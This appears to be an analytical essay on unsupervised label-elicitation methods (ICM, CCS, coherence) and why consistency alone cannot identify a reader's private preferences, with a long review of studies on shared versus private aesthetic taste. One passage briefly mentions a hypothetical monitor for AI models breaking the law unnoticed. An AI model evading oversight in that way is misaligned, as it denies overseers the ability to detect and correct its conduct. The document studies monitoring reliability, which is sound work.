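ICM would probably show the same overconfidence, because its score rewards labels that the model can predict with high probability. For 100 pairs of poems with no contradictions and the usual setting of α = 50, the score is about −3,466 if the model gives each label a probability of 50%. If the labels follow a rule that the model recognizes, and it gives each label 90%, the score rises to about −527. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the search will favor labels that follow a recognizable rule over labels the model is unsure of, whether or not the reader's preferences follow that rule.

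### Why the failure is silent

Suppose the poetry reader runs ICM on 1,000 pairs and gets labels that follow imagery. She finds no contradictions, the model gives nearly every label a high probability, and a second run produces almost the same labels. Another language model, trained on much the same text, also gives mostly the same labels. These checks would look equally good if the labels followed the sun rule, so she can't use them to find out which rule the labels follow. She could find out by comparing the labels with her own choices, but the method was meant to spare her from making any.

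The researchers who found the failures in this section all had golden labels. Wen and colleagues knew the sun rule because they had invented it. Canavan and colleagues had separate labels for stance and correctness. Shrivastava and colleagues had the Alpaca labels when ICM's accuracy collapsed.

Canavan and colleagues call this the threat of silent failure. People most want unsupervised methods for tasks without reliable labels, but without those labels they can't measure whether the methods work. Their example is a system that looks for AI models breaking the law in ways humans wouldn't notice. If it tracks the wrong feature, nobody may find out until something goes badly wrong. Good results on a standard benchmark offer little protection, because a method can do well on a shared concept and still miss a different target, as ICM did with TruthfulQA and the poems.

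Training a model on its own labels can make the problem harder to see. Some recent methods have a model answer each question many times, treat the most common answer as correct, and train the model to give that answer more often. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, when the most common answer is wrong, training rewards it and makes it more common, so the next round of labels is more confident. The share of questions where the most common answer is wrong also rises sharply with difficulty.

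In a hypothetical example, a model picks the rhyming poem in a pair six times out of ten. The majority vote labels that poem as the better one, and after training the model picks it nine times out of ten. It has become much more certain without learning anything about the reader.

For math, the same paper offers a way out of the loop by giving more weight to answers that pass a check with an external tool, which can catch an error however often the model repeats it. No such tool exists for the sun rule. Other safeguards track how the model's votes change during training and intervene before a wrong majority takes over. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that their rewards still depend on the model's own answers, and that consensus is no independent guarantee of correctness.

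Self-training does often work, and researchers still debate why. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when it works as unsettled, and lists reinforcement of the model's own preferences among the known failures. The paper examines whether the errors in a model's votes have a shared component. This matters for private preferences because scattered errors can partly cancel out across many examples. But a model that judges by rhyme when the reader judges by the sun makes the same kind of error in pair after pair, so adding pairs won't cancel it.

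In the discussion of the ICM announcement by Wen and colleagues, a commenter argued that work of this kind should report calibration, meaning how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. The commenter suggested temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a common factor, but conceded that choosing the factor takes at least a few golden labels. With two possible answers, the adjustment would change the model's confidence but never which poem it favors. At best, it would make the model unsure where it had been confidently wrong.

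Unlike someone looking for hidden crimes by AI models, the poetry reader can recognize a wrong label at a glance. Labels at chance level have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching her choices on all of ten random pairs, so a few minutes of checking would almost certainly expose the problem. Wen and colleagues likewise expect that people will still have to check whether a model interprets written principles as intended. But once the reader has marked her choices on ten pairs, the model can use them as labeled examples, and the task is no longer unsupervised.

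## Why can no amount of consistency identify a private criterion?

ICM's score depends on the texts, the prompt, the model and a few settings such as α, but not on the reader. If somebody with different taste submitted the same poems with the same prompt, the calculation would be the same, and so would the labels.

Suppose two people use the method. One always picks the poem that mentions the sun, and the other always picks the poem that doesn't. They disagree on every pair, so a label that is right for one of them is wrong for the other. If the labels match the sun lover's choices on a share *a* of the pairs, they match the sun hater's choices on 1 − *a*. Labels that are 70% accurate for one are 30% accurate for the other, and the average is always 50%:

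(a + (1 − a)) / 2 = 1/2

This argument applies to any method, including ICM, that uses only unlabeled poems and has no information about the reader in its prompt or model. Randomness in the search makes no difference, because any set of labels a run produces has an average accuracy of 50% across the two readers.

The argument doesn't rule out success on truthfulness, because a model's training text depends on what is true. If San Francisco got more rain than Boston, people would have written different things about the two cities, and a model trained on their writing would give different probabilities. But if the poetry reader hated the sun instead of loving it, the training text would be the same.

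### Labels with no information about the reader

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a reader's criterion C and a method's labels L, it is

I(C; L) = Σ P(c, l) · log₂ [P(c, l) / (P(c) · P(l))]

where the sum runs over all combinations of criterion and labels. If half of readers love the sun and half hate it, finding out which kind of reader someone is provides one bit of information. Labels that always revealed the answer would have one bit of mutual information with the criterion. With ICM, both kinds of reader have the same chance of getting any given set of labels. P(c, l) then equals P(c) · P(l), every logarithm is zero, and the mutual information is zero.

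*Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) applies the same idea to assistants that adapt to their users. The user's state S affects the information history H that the system has, and the system chooses its action A from that history. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H)

so the system's actions can't reflect more about the user than its history does. A better model can make better use of the history, but it can't add facts about the user to it. With the poems, the history contains nothing about the reader, so the right-hand side is zero.

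A method can be more than 50% accurate even if its labels have zero mutual information with readers' tastes. If 80% of readers loved the sun, a method that picked the sun poem for everyone would be right 80% of the time on average, though its labels wouldn't show who the other 20% were. The average is 50% only when opposite tastes are equally common. Mutual information doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since an action can reflect a user's state without helping the user. A method that always chose the poem each reader disliked would have a full bit of mutual information and be wrong every time.

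Even labels from thousands of people don't help if the method can't tell readers apart. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) studies "hidden context", facts that affect people's choices but are missing from the data. Standard preference learning fits a single score for each text to everyone's comparisons. The paper proves that this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many rivals voters rank below it. If 60% of readers loved the sun and 40% hated it, the sun poems would get the higher scores and the 40% would get bad recommendations. With an even split, the two kinds of poem would score the same, even though no reader is indifferent.

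### Coherence as the probability of a whole labeling

Qiu and colleagues explain which labels a method chooses when it has only coherence to go on. They label the items one at a time and add up the logarithm of each label's probability, given the labels before it:

χ = log₂ P(y₁) + log₂ P(y₂ | y₁) + … + log₂ P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole set of labels, so the coherence χ is log₂ P(y₁, …, yₙ). The most coherent labeling is therefore the one with the highest probability under the prior. This is exact for an ideal Bayesian reasoner but approximate for a language model, whose probabilities can change with the order of the examples in the prompt.

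Their example of coherence is about taste, specifically which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. Their prior gives mayonnaise on both a 30% chance and divides the other 70% equally among four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries. Mayonnaise on both has a coherence of log₂ 0.3, or −1.74 bits, while each of the other combinations has −2.51. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent answer, even though mustard is more common than mayonnaise on burgers and ketchup is more common than mayonnaise on fries.

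Suppose this prior accurately describes a restaurant's customers, and the restaurant uses coherence to guess what one of them wants. The most coherent answer would be wrong about both foods for 70% of customers. Guessing mustard and ketchup would do slightly better, since each would be right for 35% of customers instead of 30%.

### A toy prior for poems

The same calculation works for the poetry reader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's prior gives probability 1/2 to labels that follow general poem quality. It divides the other half equally among 512 private criteria, each of which is either liking or disliking one of 256 words. Each private criterion then has probability 1/1024. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every criterion picks a winner in every pair and that there are enough pairs that no two criteria produce identical labels.

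| Labels follow | Prior probability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| General quality | 1/2 | −1 bit |
| Likes "sun" | 1/1024 | −10 bits |
| Dislikes "sun" | 1/1024 | −10 bits |
| None of the criteria | 0 | −∞ |

The quality labels are 512 times as probable as the sun labels, a gap of 9 bits, so a method that maximizes coherence will give everyone the quality labels, including the sun lover. This is a reasonable bet if the prior is accurate, because half of readers would get perfect labels and the other half would get 50% accuracy on average, for an overall accuracy of 75%.

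Adding more unlabeled poems doesn't close the gap. After a few dozen labels, only one criterion still fits, so the model gives every later label a probability of 1. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, those later labels add nothing to the score, and the sun labels score −10 bits whether there are 50 pairs or 50,000.

The gap can close if the rules are imperfect, but that doesn't help the reader. Suppose the model assigns a quality rule a 90% probability of being right about each label and a word rule a 99% probability, because checking for a word is easier than judging quality. Labels that follow a word rule then lose fewer bits per pair, and after 66 pairs they overtake the quality labels. But this happens for all 512 word rules at once, so the method has a 512-way tie that includes both "likes sun" and "dislikes sun".

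Qiu and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that a search for coherence could settle on any consistent story, such as a conspiracy theory. They answer that pretraining already makes most such stories improbable, but they leave open whether it always singles out the right one. For the method to work, they require the correct labels to be more coherent than the average labeling drawn from the prior. Under the toy prior, half the draws have a coherence of −1 bit and half have −10, so the average is −5.5. The quality labels are above this average, but the sun labels are not. When the correct labels are not above the average, the search may, under their theory, settle on labels that are coherent but wrong.

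The toy prior also makes the task easier by giving the reader's rule some initial probability. Qiu and colleagues point out that a user could choose a different prior, including a model of human preferences. A prior trained on this reader's past choices might well rank the sun labels first, but those choices would then have supplied the missing information.

### Any rule can satisfy the CCS loss

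There was already a proof of this kind for CCS. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that its loss can't distinguish knowledge from an arbitrary rule. Take any rule h that answers each question with 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", and set the two probabilities in the loss to p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is then

(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

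which is the best possible score. For the question "Is poem A better?", the sun lover's rule gives probabilities of 1 and 0 whenever poem A is the one with the sun, and the sun hater's rule gives 0 and 1. Both have a loss of zero. So does a rule that picks the winner by tossing a coin, as long as it sticks with the result.

A second theorem covers probabilities that are less than certain. It shows that any function that CCS might learn can be changed to give any other set of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the function disagrees with those answers, the change replaces both probabilities p with 1 − p. For instance, 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.2 and 0.9. The theorem requires a small correction to the original loss formula, which rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Without the correction, the loss in this example would rise from 0.02 to 0.05.

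These theorems show that such functions exist, but they don't show that CCS will learn them. CCS uses very simple functions, which may not be able to express every rule. Which function it learns depends on the model, the prompt and the details of training, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no reason why these should favor knowledge.

They therefore tested what the methods learn in practice. In one experiment with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, they added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt about a movie review. CCS and two other unsupervised methods had done well at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the added words. The other two methods had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Many of the CCS runs had too, with 100% accuracy, though the runs differed only in their random starting values. A model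 tuned to follow instructions was more resistant.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS often made the same predictions as PCA, which has no consistency requirement. The requirement may therefore have contributed little even where CCS worked.

### How far the theorems apply to ICM

ICM's rule against contradictions is as permissive as the CCS loss. For the poems, any choice of winner in each pair satisfies the rule, so 1,000 pairs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labelings without a contradiction.

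A stricter consistency rule wouldn't separate the two readers either. We could require that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. But any ranking that obeys this rule still obeys it when reversed, so a reader's tastes and their exact opposite both pass.

Burns and colleagues describe another way to use logic, this time to find out which end of the CCS scale means "true" without any labels. A statement that joins two others with "and" is true only if both parts are true, so "true" should be the rarer answer for such statements. This might show which end means "true", but it can't show whether "the reader prefers the sun poem" is true, because the sun lover's answers and the sun hater's answers are both consistent with the logic of "and".

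Mutual predictability rules out many labelings, such as ones based on coin tosses, because a model can't predict one toss from the others. The theorems about CCS therefore don't fully apply to ICM, which won't accept just any set of labels. But ICM still accepts labels that follow any rule the model can learn from examples, and both "likes the sun" and "dislikes the sun" are easy to learn.

Under the toy prior, mutual predictability doesn't even favor general quality. If all the labels but one follow the sun rule, the model can infer the rule and predict the remaining label with certainty. The same is true of the other 512 criteria, so all 513 get a perfect score of zero. The 9-bit gap appears only in the coherence measure of Qiu and colleagues, which also counts the first few labels, before the rule is clear. In practice, the prior can still influence ICM, because ICM's search starts with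 only a few labeled items. Real models also make mistakes, so the score will favor whichever rule the model applies most reliably.

Shrivastava and colleagues found a more direct link between the two methods. Their version of mutual predictability that uses a model's activations is another form of margin maximization, much like the confidence term in CCS. Margin maximization looks for a rule that sorts the items into two clearly separated groups, which could be poems with and without the word "sun", or poems that rhyme and poems that don't.

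Farquhar and colleagues expect that future methods, which might use more of the structure of knowledge than CCS does, will avoid crude distractions like "Banana" but have trouble with other people's beliefs, which are also consistent and which a powerful model can simulate. One reply, which they attribute to Burns, is that a model contains only a few features that resemble knowledge, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. They disagree, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Even if the list for the poetry reader contained only "likes the sun" and "dislikes the sun", a method would still need to know something about her to choose between them.

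### When accuracy is above or below 50%

The 50% figure is an average over readers with opposite tastes, and accuracy for one reader can be quite different. Suppose the sun poem is better written in 600 of 1,000 pairs. Labels that follow quality would then be 60% accurate for the sun lover and 40% accurate for the sun hater. A researcher who tested only the sun lover might conclude that the method had learned something about her. Repeating the test with many other words, half liked and half disliked, would show that the method hadn't learned anything about her.

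Real readers also aren't evenly split between each taste and its opposite, since few people prefer clumsy poems to skillful ones. The argument therefore applies only to the part of each person's taste that differs from what the model would predict for people in general.

A method can also do better if the choice of texts reveals the criterion. Wen and colleagues made sure that exactly one poem in each pair contained "sun". If each poem independently contains a word with probability p, the chance that exactly one poem in a pair contains it is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. The chance of this happening in 100 pairs in a row is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, so anyone who noticed the pattern could safely conclude that somebody had built the dataset around that word.

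A dataset's design can reveal which word a person's preferences depend on without revealing whether that person likes or dislikes it. Under the toy prior, identifying the sun lover's criterion takes 10 bits: one to establish that the criterion is private, eight to pick out the word from 256, and one to settle whether she likes or dislikes it. The dataset's design reveals the first nine. Without the last bit, a method would label either every pair correctly or every pair incorrectly, so its average accuracy would still be 50%. One labeled pair from the reader would supply that bit. A model might also guess that people more often build datasets around things they like. That guess would be reasonable and could beat 50%, but the evidence for it would come from how the researchers chose the poems.

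ICM might find the sun rule even if no one intended it to. The rule gives an answer for every pair, whereas a rule about most other words would often leave a tie, so labels that follow the sun rule could be unusually easy to predict from one another. If ICM found the rule but not which way to apply it, each run would score close to 0% or close to 100%. Labels that followed an unrelated rule would score about 50% in every run. Both cases could average 50%, so the scores of individual runs would help tell them apart.

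This also makes one common way of scoring unsupervised methods unsuitable for private preferences. Burns and colleagues, and later Farquhar and colleagues, used correct labels to decide which of a method's two groups meant "yes". Canavan and colleagues likewise chose whichever direction scored better when they tested methods that read activations. This adds only one bit of outside information on a test of truthfulness, but on the poems that bit could be all that was missing. A method that had every answer backwards would get a reported accuracy of 100%.

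An unsupervised method can also take its criterion from the prompt, even if that criterion is a strange personal rule. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the prompt described a character called Alice who dislikes capitalism and so avoids giving "company" as the topic of a text, even when it is correct. Almost half of the CCS runs with Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, though they were usually correct on other topics.

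### Larger models, better searches and more compute

A larger model can help a lot with a shared concept. On TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues found that ICM did moderately worse than golden labels with an 8-billion-parameter model but about as well with a 70-billion-parameter one. On the poems, a larger model might judge quality better and so produce different labels, but the accuracy of those labels, averaged over the sun lover and the sun hater, would still be 50%.

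A larger model could do better in two ways. It may have been trained on something the reader wrote, in which case her taste is no longer private with respect to that model. It may also detect a clue that a smaller model would miss, such as the pattern in the choice of poems. Both ways rely on information about her that was already available.

A better search doesn't help, because it only gets closer to the highest-scoring labels. Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks an item and draws a new label for it based on all the others. A standard theorem shows that, if the search runs long enough, each labeling appears with probability proportional to 2^(βχ), where β sets how strongly the search favors coherence. The theorem requires that the search can move between labelings, so suppose the toy prior gives a negligible but nonzero probability to all the labelings that fit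 no criterion. With β at 1, the reader's sun labels would then appear about once in 1,024 draws. With β at 2, they would appear about once in 263,000, so favoring coherence more strongly makes the search find them less often.

Restarting the search has the same problem. Mahbub and colleagues run ICM from several random starting points and keep the labels with the highest score. If one run found the sun labels and another found the quality labels, the researchers would discard the sun labels, which the reader wanted, because the quality labels would score higher on coherence.

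More compute can improve answers when the model's prior favors the right ones. In an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, Gibbs sampling raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on new grade-school math problems from roughly 30% to 40%. They also ran it with Claude 3.5 Haiku for 2,048 rounds on 12 science questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, and by the end the model was describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say they lightly cherry-picked this setup and that two others gave less consistent results. Still, the answers became more alike without any evidence that a user wanted that style.

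Another option is to produce many labelings in the hope that one is right. Canavan and colleagues explored this for truthfulness by combining many unsupervised predictors. Under the toy prior, a list of all 513 labelings would include the reader's, but choosing hers would require information about her. A majority vote wouldn't help, because each "likes" rule cancels the matching "dislikes" rule, which leaves the quality labels the method would have chosen anyway.

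## How much of a real person's preference is private?

Real readers partly agree with one another and sometimes contradict themselves, unlike the sun lover, whose choices don't depend on anyone else's taste and never change. Psychologists have measured both effects by having many people rate the same pictures, faces or voices twice.

### Splitting a rating into three parts

In this invented example, three readers rate three poems from 1 to 7, and rate them again a week later.

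| Reader | Sunrise poem | Harbor poem | Orchard poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6, then 6 | 4, then 6 | 1, then 1 |
| Ben | 2, then 4 | 5, then 5 | 4, then 4 |
| Chloe | 7, then 5 | 2, then 2 | 3, then 5 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The bottom row is shared taste. Private taste is the stable gap between one reader and that row: Ben's two ratings of the sunrise poem average 3, which is two points below the group. Noise is whatever changes from one week to the next. Ben's rating of 2 in the first week therefore breaks down as

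2 = 4 (average of all ratings) + 1 (shared liking for this poem) − 2 (Ben's taste) − 1 (noise)

The variance of each part is its average squared size, which is 0.67 for shared taste, 2 for private taste and 0.44 for noise. Private taste makes up 2 / 2.67, or 75%, of the variation that lasts from week to week. Published studies correct this calculation because noise can be mistaken for taste in a small table.

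Someone who knew only the bottom row would guess that every reader ranks the poems sunrise, harbor, orchard. That guess is right for all three of Ana's comparisons, two of Chloe's and one of Ben's, or six out of nine.

A fourth reader might rate every poem two points lower than Ana does, either because she enjoys poetry less or because she rates more strictly. *Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) introduced this way of measuring taste and reported results under both readings. The distinction doesn't matter for comparisons, because lowering both ratings by two points doesn't change which of two poems she prefers. The private shares in the next table leave out strictness.

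### Faces, paintings and poems

People can disagree widely about which faces are attractive even when Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that measures how reliable the average rating is, is high. Alpha rises with the number of raters, even if they agree only slightly. Hönekopp points out that 80 raters whose ratings correlate at only 0.10 would produce an alpha of 0.90. Many researchers used to write that people largely agree about which faces are attractive, and their evidence was usually alpha.

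*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* found the same contrast in real people's ratings of the beauty of photographs. When the researchers split the raters into random halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976, but the ratings of two individuals correlated at only about 0.40. A model trained on everyone's ratings together could therefore predict the average almost perfectly and still predict one person's ratings poorly.

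Researchers can distinguish private taste from inconsistent ratings only if people rate the same things twice. A correlation of 0.40 between different people's ratings doesn't by itself show that taste is mostly private. If each person's own ratings from two sessions also correlated at 0.40, people would agree with others as well as they agreed with themselves, and all their stable taste would be shared.

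Hönekopp ran three experiments in which people rated faces twice, a week apart. Leder and colleagues later used the same procedure for faces and abstract paintings.

| What people rated | Private share of stable taste | Correlation with own ratings a week later | Correlation between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 white faces (Hönekopp) | 49% | 0.74 | 0.39–0.40 |
| 60 Asian, Black and white faces (Hönekopp) | 56% | 0.72 | 0.31–0.34 |
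| 54 white faces (Hönekopp) | 44% | 0.73 | 0.42–0.43 |
| 100 men's faces (Leder) | 36% | 0.80 | 0.48–0.58 |
| 100 abstract paintings (Leder) | 74% | 0.71 | 0.19–0.21 |

Hönekopp's smaller experiments each had about 30 participants, and the largest had 100. The private share for his faces would rise to between 57% and 65% if differences in how strictly people rate were counted as taste. Some of those differences probably are taste, since people who gave higher ratings on average also tended to look at the faces for longer. Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues tested more than 35,000 people online and also estimated that people agree about faces roughly as much as they disagree, Medical News Today reported.

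The private share for paintings is about twice that for faces in the same study, though people were nearly as consistent with themselves about paintings. *Beauty and the beholder* (Vessel and Rubin, 2010) had found the same pattern with photographs of real scenes and abstract images. Each person's preferences were consistent for both, but people agreed much less about the abstract images. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) found that agreement was highest for faces, then landscapes, and very low for architecture and artworks. The ranking was similar when people had to press keys rapidly to keep an image on the screen, so it doesn't seem to be caused by the use of rating scales.

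*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed ratings from more than 1,500 twins. Differences between individuals accounted for 69% of the total variation in ratings of abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. These figures aren't directly comparable with the private shares in the table because they include differences in how strictly people rate, and the total variation includes noise.

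People can disagree even on judgments that sound factual. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rating how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked agreed with themselves at 0.87 and with others at 0.79. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. Dividing agreement with others by agreement with oneself gives a rough estimate of how much of the judgment is shared, about 91% for gender and 60% for dominance.

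Preferences for poems seem more like preferences for paintings than for faces. Belfi and colleagues studied more than 400 readers, according to the Max Planck Society's *Pictures in your head*. Readers who disagreed about a poem's appeal still generally agreed about whether its emotional content was positive or negative. A model could therefore learn from other people's writing that a poem is sad, but not whether a particular reader likes sad poems. In *The Influence of Sensory Modality on Aesthetic Judgments of Poetry*, Frame, Mehl and colleagues also found low agreement about poems' appeal, whether people read them, heard them, or did both.

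An older dataset appears to show the opposite. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards had about 100 literature students write down their impressions of 13 poems, and concluded that he had a hundred different verdicts. *On Elementary Affective Decisions* describes a later statistical analysis that found significant agreement on 37 of 40 rating scales. But agreement can be statistically significant and still weak, and Richards had chosen poems he considered very different in quality.

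### Similar items leave more to private taste

The private share depends heavily on how much the items being judged vary in quality. When Hönekopp reanalyzed the three experiments using only the faces with middling average ratings, the private share rose to 84%. With only the most and least attractive faces, it fell to 35%. The variance due to private taste hardly differed, at 0.64 in one set and 0.68 in the other, but the variance due to shared taste was 0.13 among the middling faces and 1.26 among the extremes.

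How much of a person's taste in faces or poems is private therefore depends on which ones are being compared. Most readers would choose a Keats sonnet over a greeting-card verse, so a model that knows only shared taste would predict most of their choices. Shared taste would be much less useful for predicting a choice between two Keats sonnets. Wen and colleagues had one chat model write both poems in every pair, which probably kept them close in quality. Shared taste might not have helped much, then, even if their imaginary reader had cared about quality.

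The same applies to chatbots. When a chatbot can produce only one good answer, choosing it takes little information about the user. As models improve and more of the candidate answers are good, the choice among them depends more on the user's taste.

### How often people contradict themselves

If a person chooses differently on two days, no fixed prediction can match both choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeated their choices between chatbot answers. The participants compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons in which they had preferred one answer, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

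With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, even if the comparisons were independent. Changing an answer to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent, which makes people look a little less reliable than if they had been forced to choose.

A predictor can do better than 68%, because its own answers needn't be noisy. Suppose someone picks the answer she really prefers 80% of the time, and mistakes in the two sessions are independent. Her choices match when both are right or both are wrong:

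0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A predictor that always named her real preference would then agree with 80% of her choices, which is the most optimistic case. If 36% of the comparisons were obvious to her and she tossed a coin for the rest, her choices on the retest would also match her first choices 68% of the time, but no predictor could exceed 68%. The retest rate therefore implies a ceiling between 68% and 80%, assuming every mismatch was a change of side.

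The same paper trained a model on some participants' choices and tested it on others' strong preferences. The model was right 72.8% of the time, close to the 74% rate at which people repeated such choices. But with a 74% retest rate, the maximum possible accuracy could be as high as 85%, so the model may still be missing a good deal. The model also had access to each person's stored memories, so its accuracy doesn't measure shared taste alone.

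Retest rates can make people's taste look more stable than it is, because people who remember an earlier answer may repeat it out of habit. People can also change their minds for good reasons, and those changes count as noise in a study with only two sessions.

### People who judge model outputs

Most data on chatbot preferences contains one judgment from each person on each item. It can show how often people disagree, but not how much of the disagreement is private taste.

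In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers chose between stories by leading models and agreed only slightly more often than chance. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both answers are equally common, this means two readers make the same choice about 53.5% of the time.

The paper argues that readers weighed the stories' qualities differently, rather than making random errors. Its evidence is that readers' overall choices were related to their own ratings of particular qualities. This is plausible, especially since the stories were similar in quality. But a reader who picked a favorite almost at random might then rate its qualities to match, so having readers repeat the comparisons would be a stronger test.

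People agree more about other kinds of output. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), people choosing between chatbot replies had an alpha of 0.25, and their choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time. The dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement with their own annotators. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time. The conversion used for the stories puts agreement at about 75% on law and regulation and 67% on the arts.

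The paper on research reports treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for models trained on these labels, and attributes most of its own model's remaining error to ambiguous pairs. The bound is reasonable for a model that makes the same prediction for every expert, though such a model could beat it somewhat by predicting the majority choice. The bound doesn't apply to a model that is given the expert's identity. For example, two experts with firm and opposite tastes would disagree on every pair, but a model that has learned both tastes could predict every choice.

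*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a pseudonymous person and a detailed profile, so researchers can study individuals. Its 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored the replies. The project sought out controversial and value-laden topics, so disagreement should be higher than in everyday use. Two people's scores for the same text are also hard to compare, because participants scored replies in their own conversations.

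Noise may be one reason Eldagla and colleagues gained little by adding a term for each user to their model. Repeated judgments from the same people would show how much of the disagreement about chatbot answers is noise.

### How far shared taste can take a predictor

The variances that Leder and colleagues published for people rating by their own taste are enough to estimate what each kind of knowledge is worth. The following figures are an illustrative calculation, not results from their study. Suppose a person sees two random pictures and prefers the one she would rate higher that day. If all the parts of a rating follow bell curves and there are no ties, a predictor's accuracy is

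1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

where s is the fraction of the variance in her ratings that the predictor can account for, leaving out strictness. For paintings, the variances are 0.46 for shared taste, 1.34 for private taste and 0.66 for noise. A predictor that knows only shared taste has s = 0.46 / 2.46, or 0.19, and an accuracy of 64%.

| Who or what predicts the choice | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
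| A predictor that knows shared taste perfectly | 64% | 75% |
| The person's own choice a week earlier | 76% | 79% |
| A predictor that also knows her private taste | 83% | 85% |

Knowing the person's taste improves prediction accuracy by up to 19 percentage points for paintings and 10 for faces. The remaining errors come from noise, which more information about her taste would not remove. Shared taste is a weaker predictor when the pictures are of similar quality. By the same formula, a predictor based on shared taste is about 61% accurate for Hönekopp's middling faces, compared with 71% for all his faces.

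A method like ICM has no information about the individual, so it can at best reach the top row on average. It would reach it only if its labels followed average human taste, and the results on political statements show that the labels may not.

Averages also hide people with unusual taste. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, most people's ratings correlated moderately with other people's, but a few people's correlated negatively. For those few, predictions based on shared taste would be worse than guessing.

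Test sets built from majority votes, like the one for Alpaca, also hide the preferences of people who disagree with the majority. If three of the four voters prefer a detailed reply and one prefers a short one, the label favors the detailed reply. A method could match every label and still regularly choose the wrong reply for the fourth person.

### Private taste can still be predictable

Unlike the sun rule, a taste can count as private in these studies even if other facts about the person would reveal it. It only has to differ from the average in a stable way.

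The preferences of a person's relatives and friends provide some information about that person's own. Mind Hacks' *Social influences on the beautiful face* (2008) describes a study by Bronstad and Russell in which people in close social groups, such as families and friends, agreed more about faces than others did. In the twin data, Bignardi and colleagues found that the ratings of unrelated people correlated at 0.54 on average, compared with 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.64 for identical twins. All three figures are probably a little high, because the researchers excluded people whose repeated ratings were inconsistent.

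The benefit is small. If these correlations replace √s in the formula, a stranger's choice would match a person's in about 68% of pairs, and an identical twin's would match in about 72%. Most of what makes taste individual apparently isn't shared even by identical twins. Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015), an account of the research by Germine and colleagues, attributes differences in taste for faces largely to people's life experiences.

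Psychological traits can also help predict preferences. In *Evaluating Poetry* (Chaudhuri, Pickering and Bhattacharya, 2024), 96 people rated 25 short poems. Readers generally found a poem more appealing if it was easy to read, but how much this mattered varied with how vividly they could imagine sounds. A questionnaire about imagined sounds, a profile or an interview might therefore improve predictions of someone's taste in poems without that person labeling any.

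## Can a group, a profile or a stated rule replace labeled examples?

A model that has no labels from a reader may still have a list of the groups she belongs to, a record of her life and opinions, or her own account of what she likes. A sentence that states her rule for what she likes is the strongest of these, and a group name is usually the weakest because it applies equally to everybody in the group.

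### Groups

Mahbub and colleagues used ICM to infer how described groups would answer questions. For countries, they took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, and had Llama 70B label claims about what most people in a country would say, such as that most Brazilians think women should have equal rights with men. For US politics, they used OpinionQA and the majority answers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. The chat version of the same model then answered new questions for the same group, with the ICM labels in its prompt as examples.

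| | No examples | ICM labels | Golden labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA (13 countries) | 63.9% | 71.7% | about 71% |
| OpinionQA (3 political groups) | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.0% |

ICM matched the golden labels without using any survey answers, but political independents and some countries didn't gain. ICM's own labels were right about 90% of the time for Democrats and Republicans but only 76% of the time for independents. People call themselves independent for many different reasons, so there may be no typical independent for a model to learn about.

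The researchers also tested four conversation styles, such as "direct, concise, fact-first" and "empathetic coach". With ICM's examples, accuracy rose from 67% to 74% for the direct style and from 85% to 97% for the coach. Unlike a country name such as "Brazil", these style names describe the preference itself, so this part of the study is closer to a test of stated rules.

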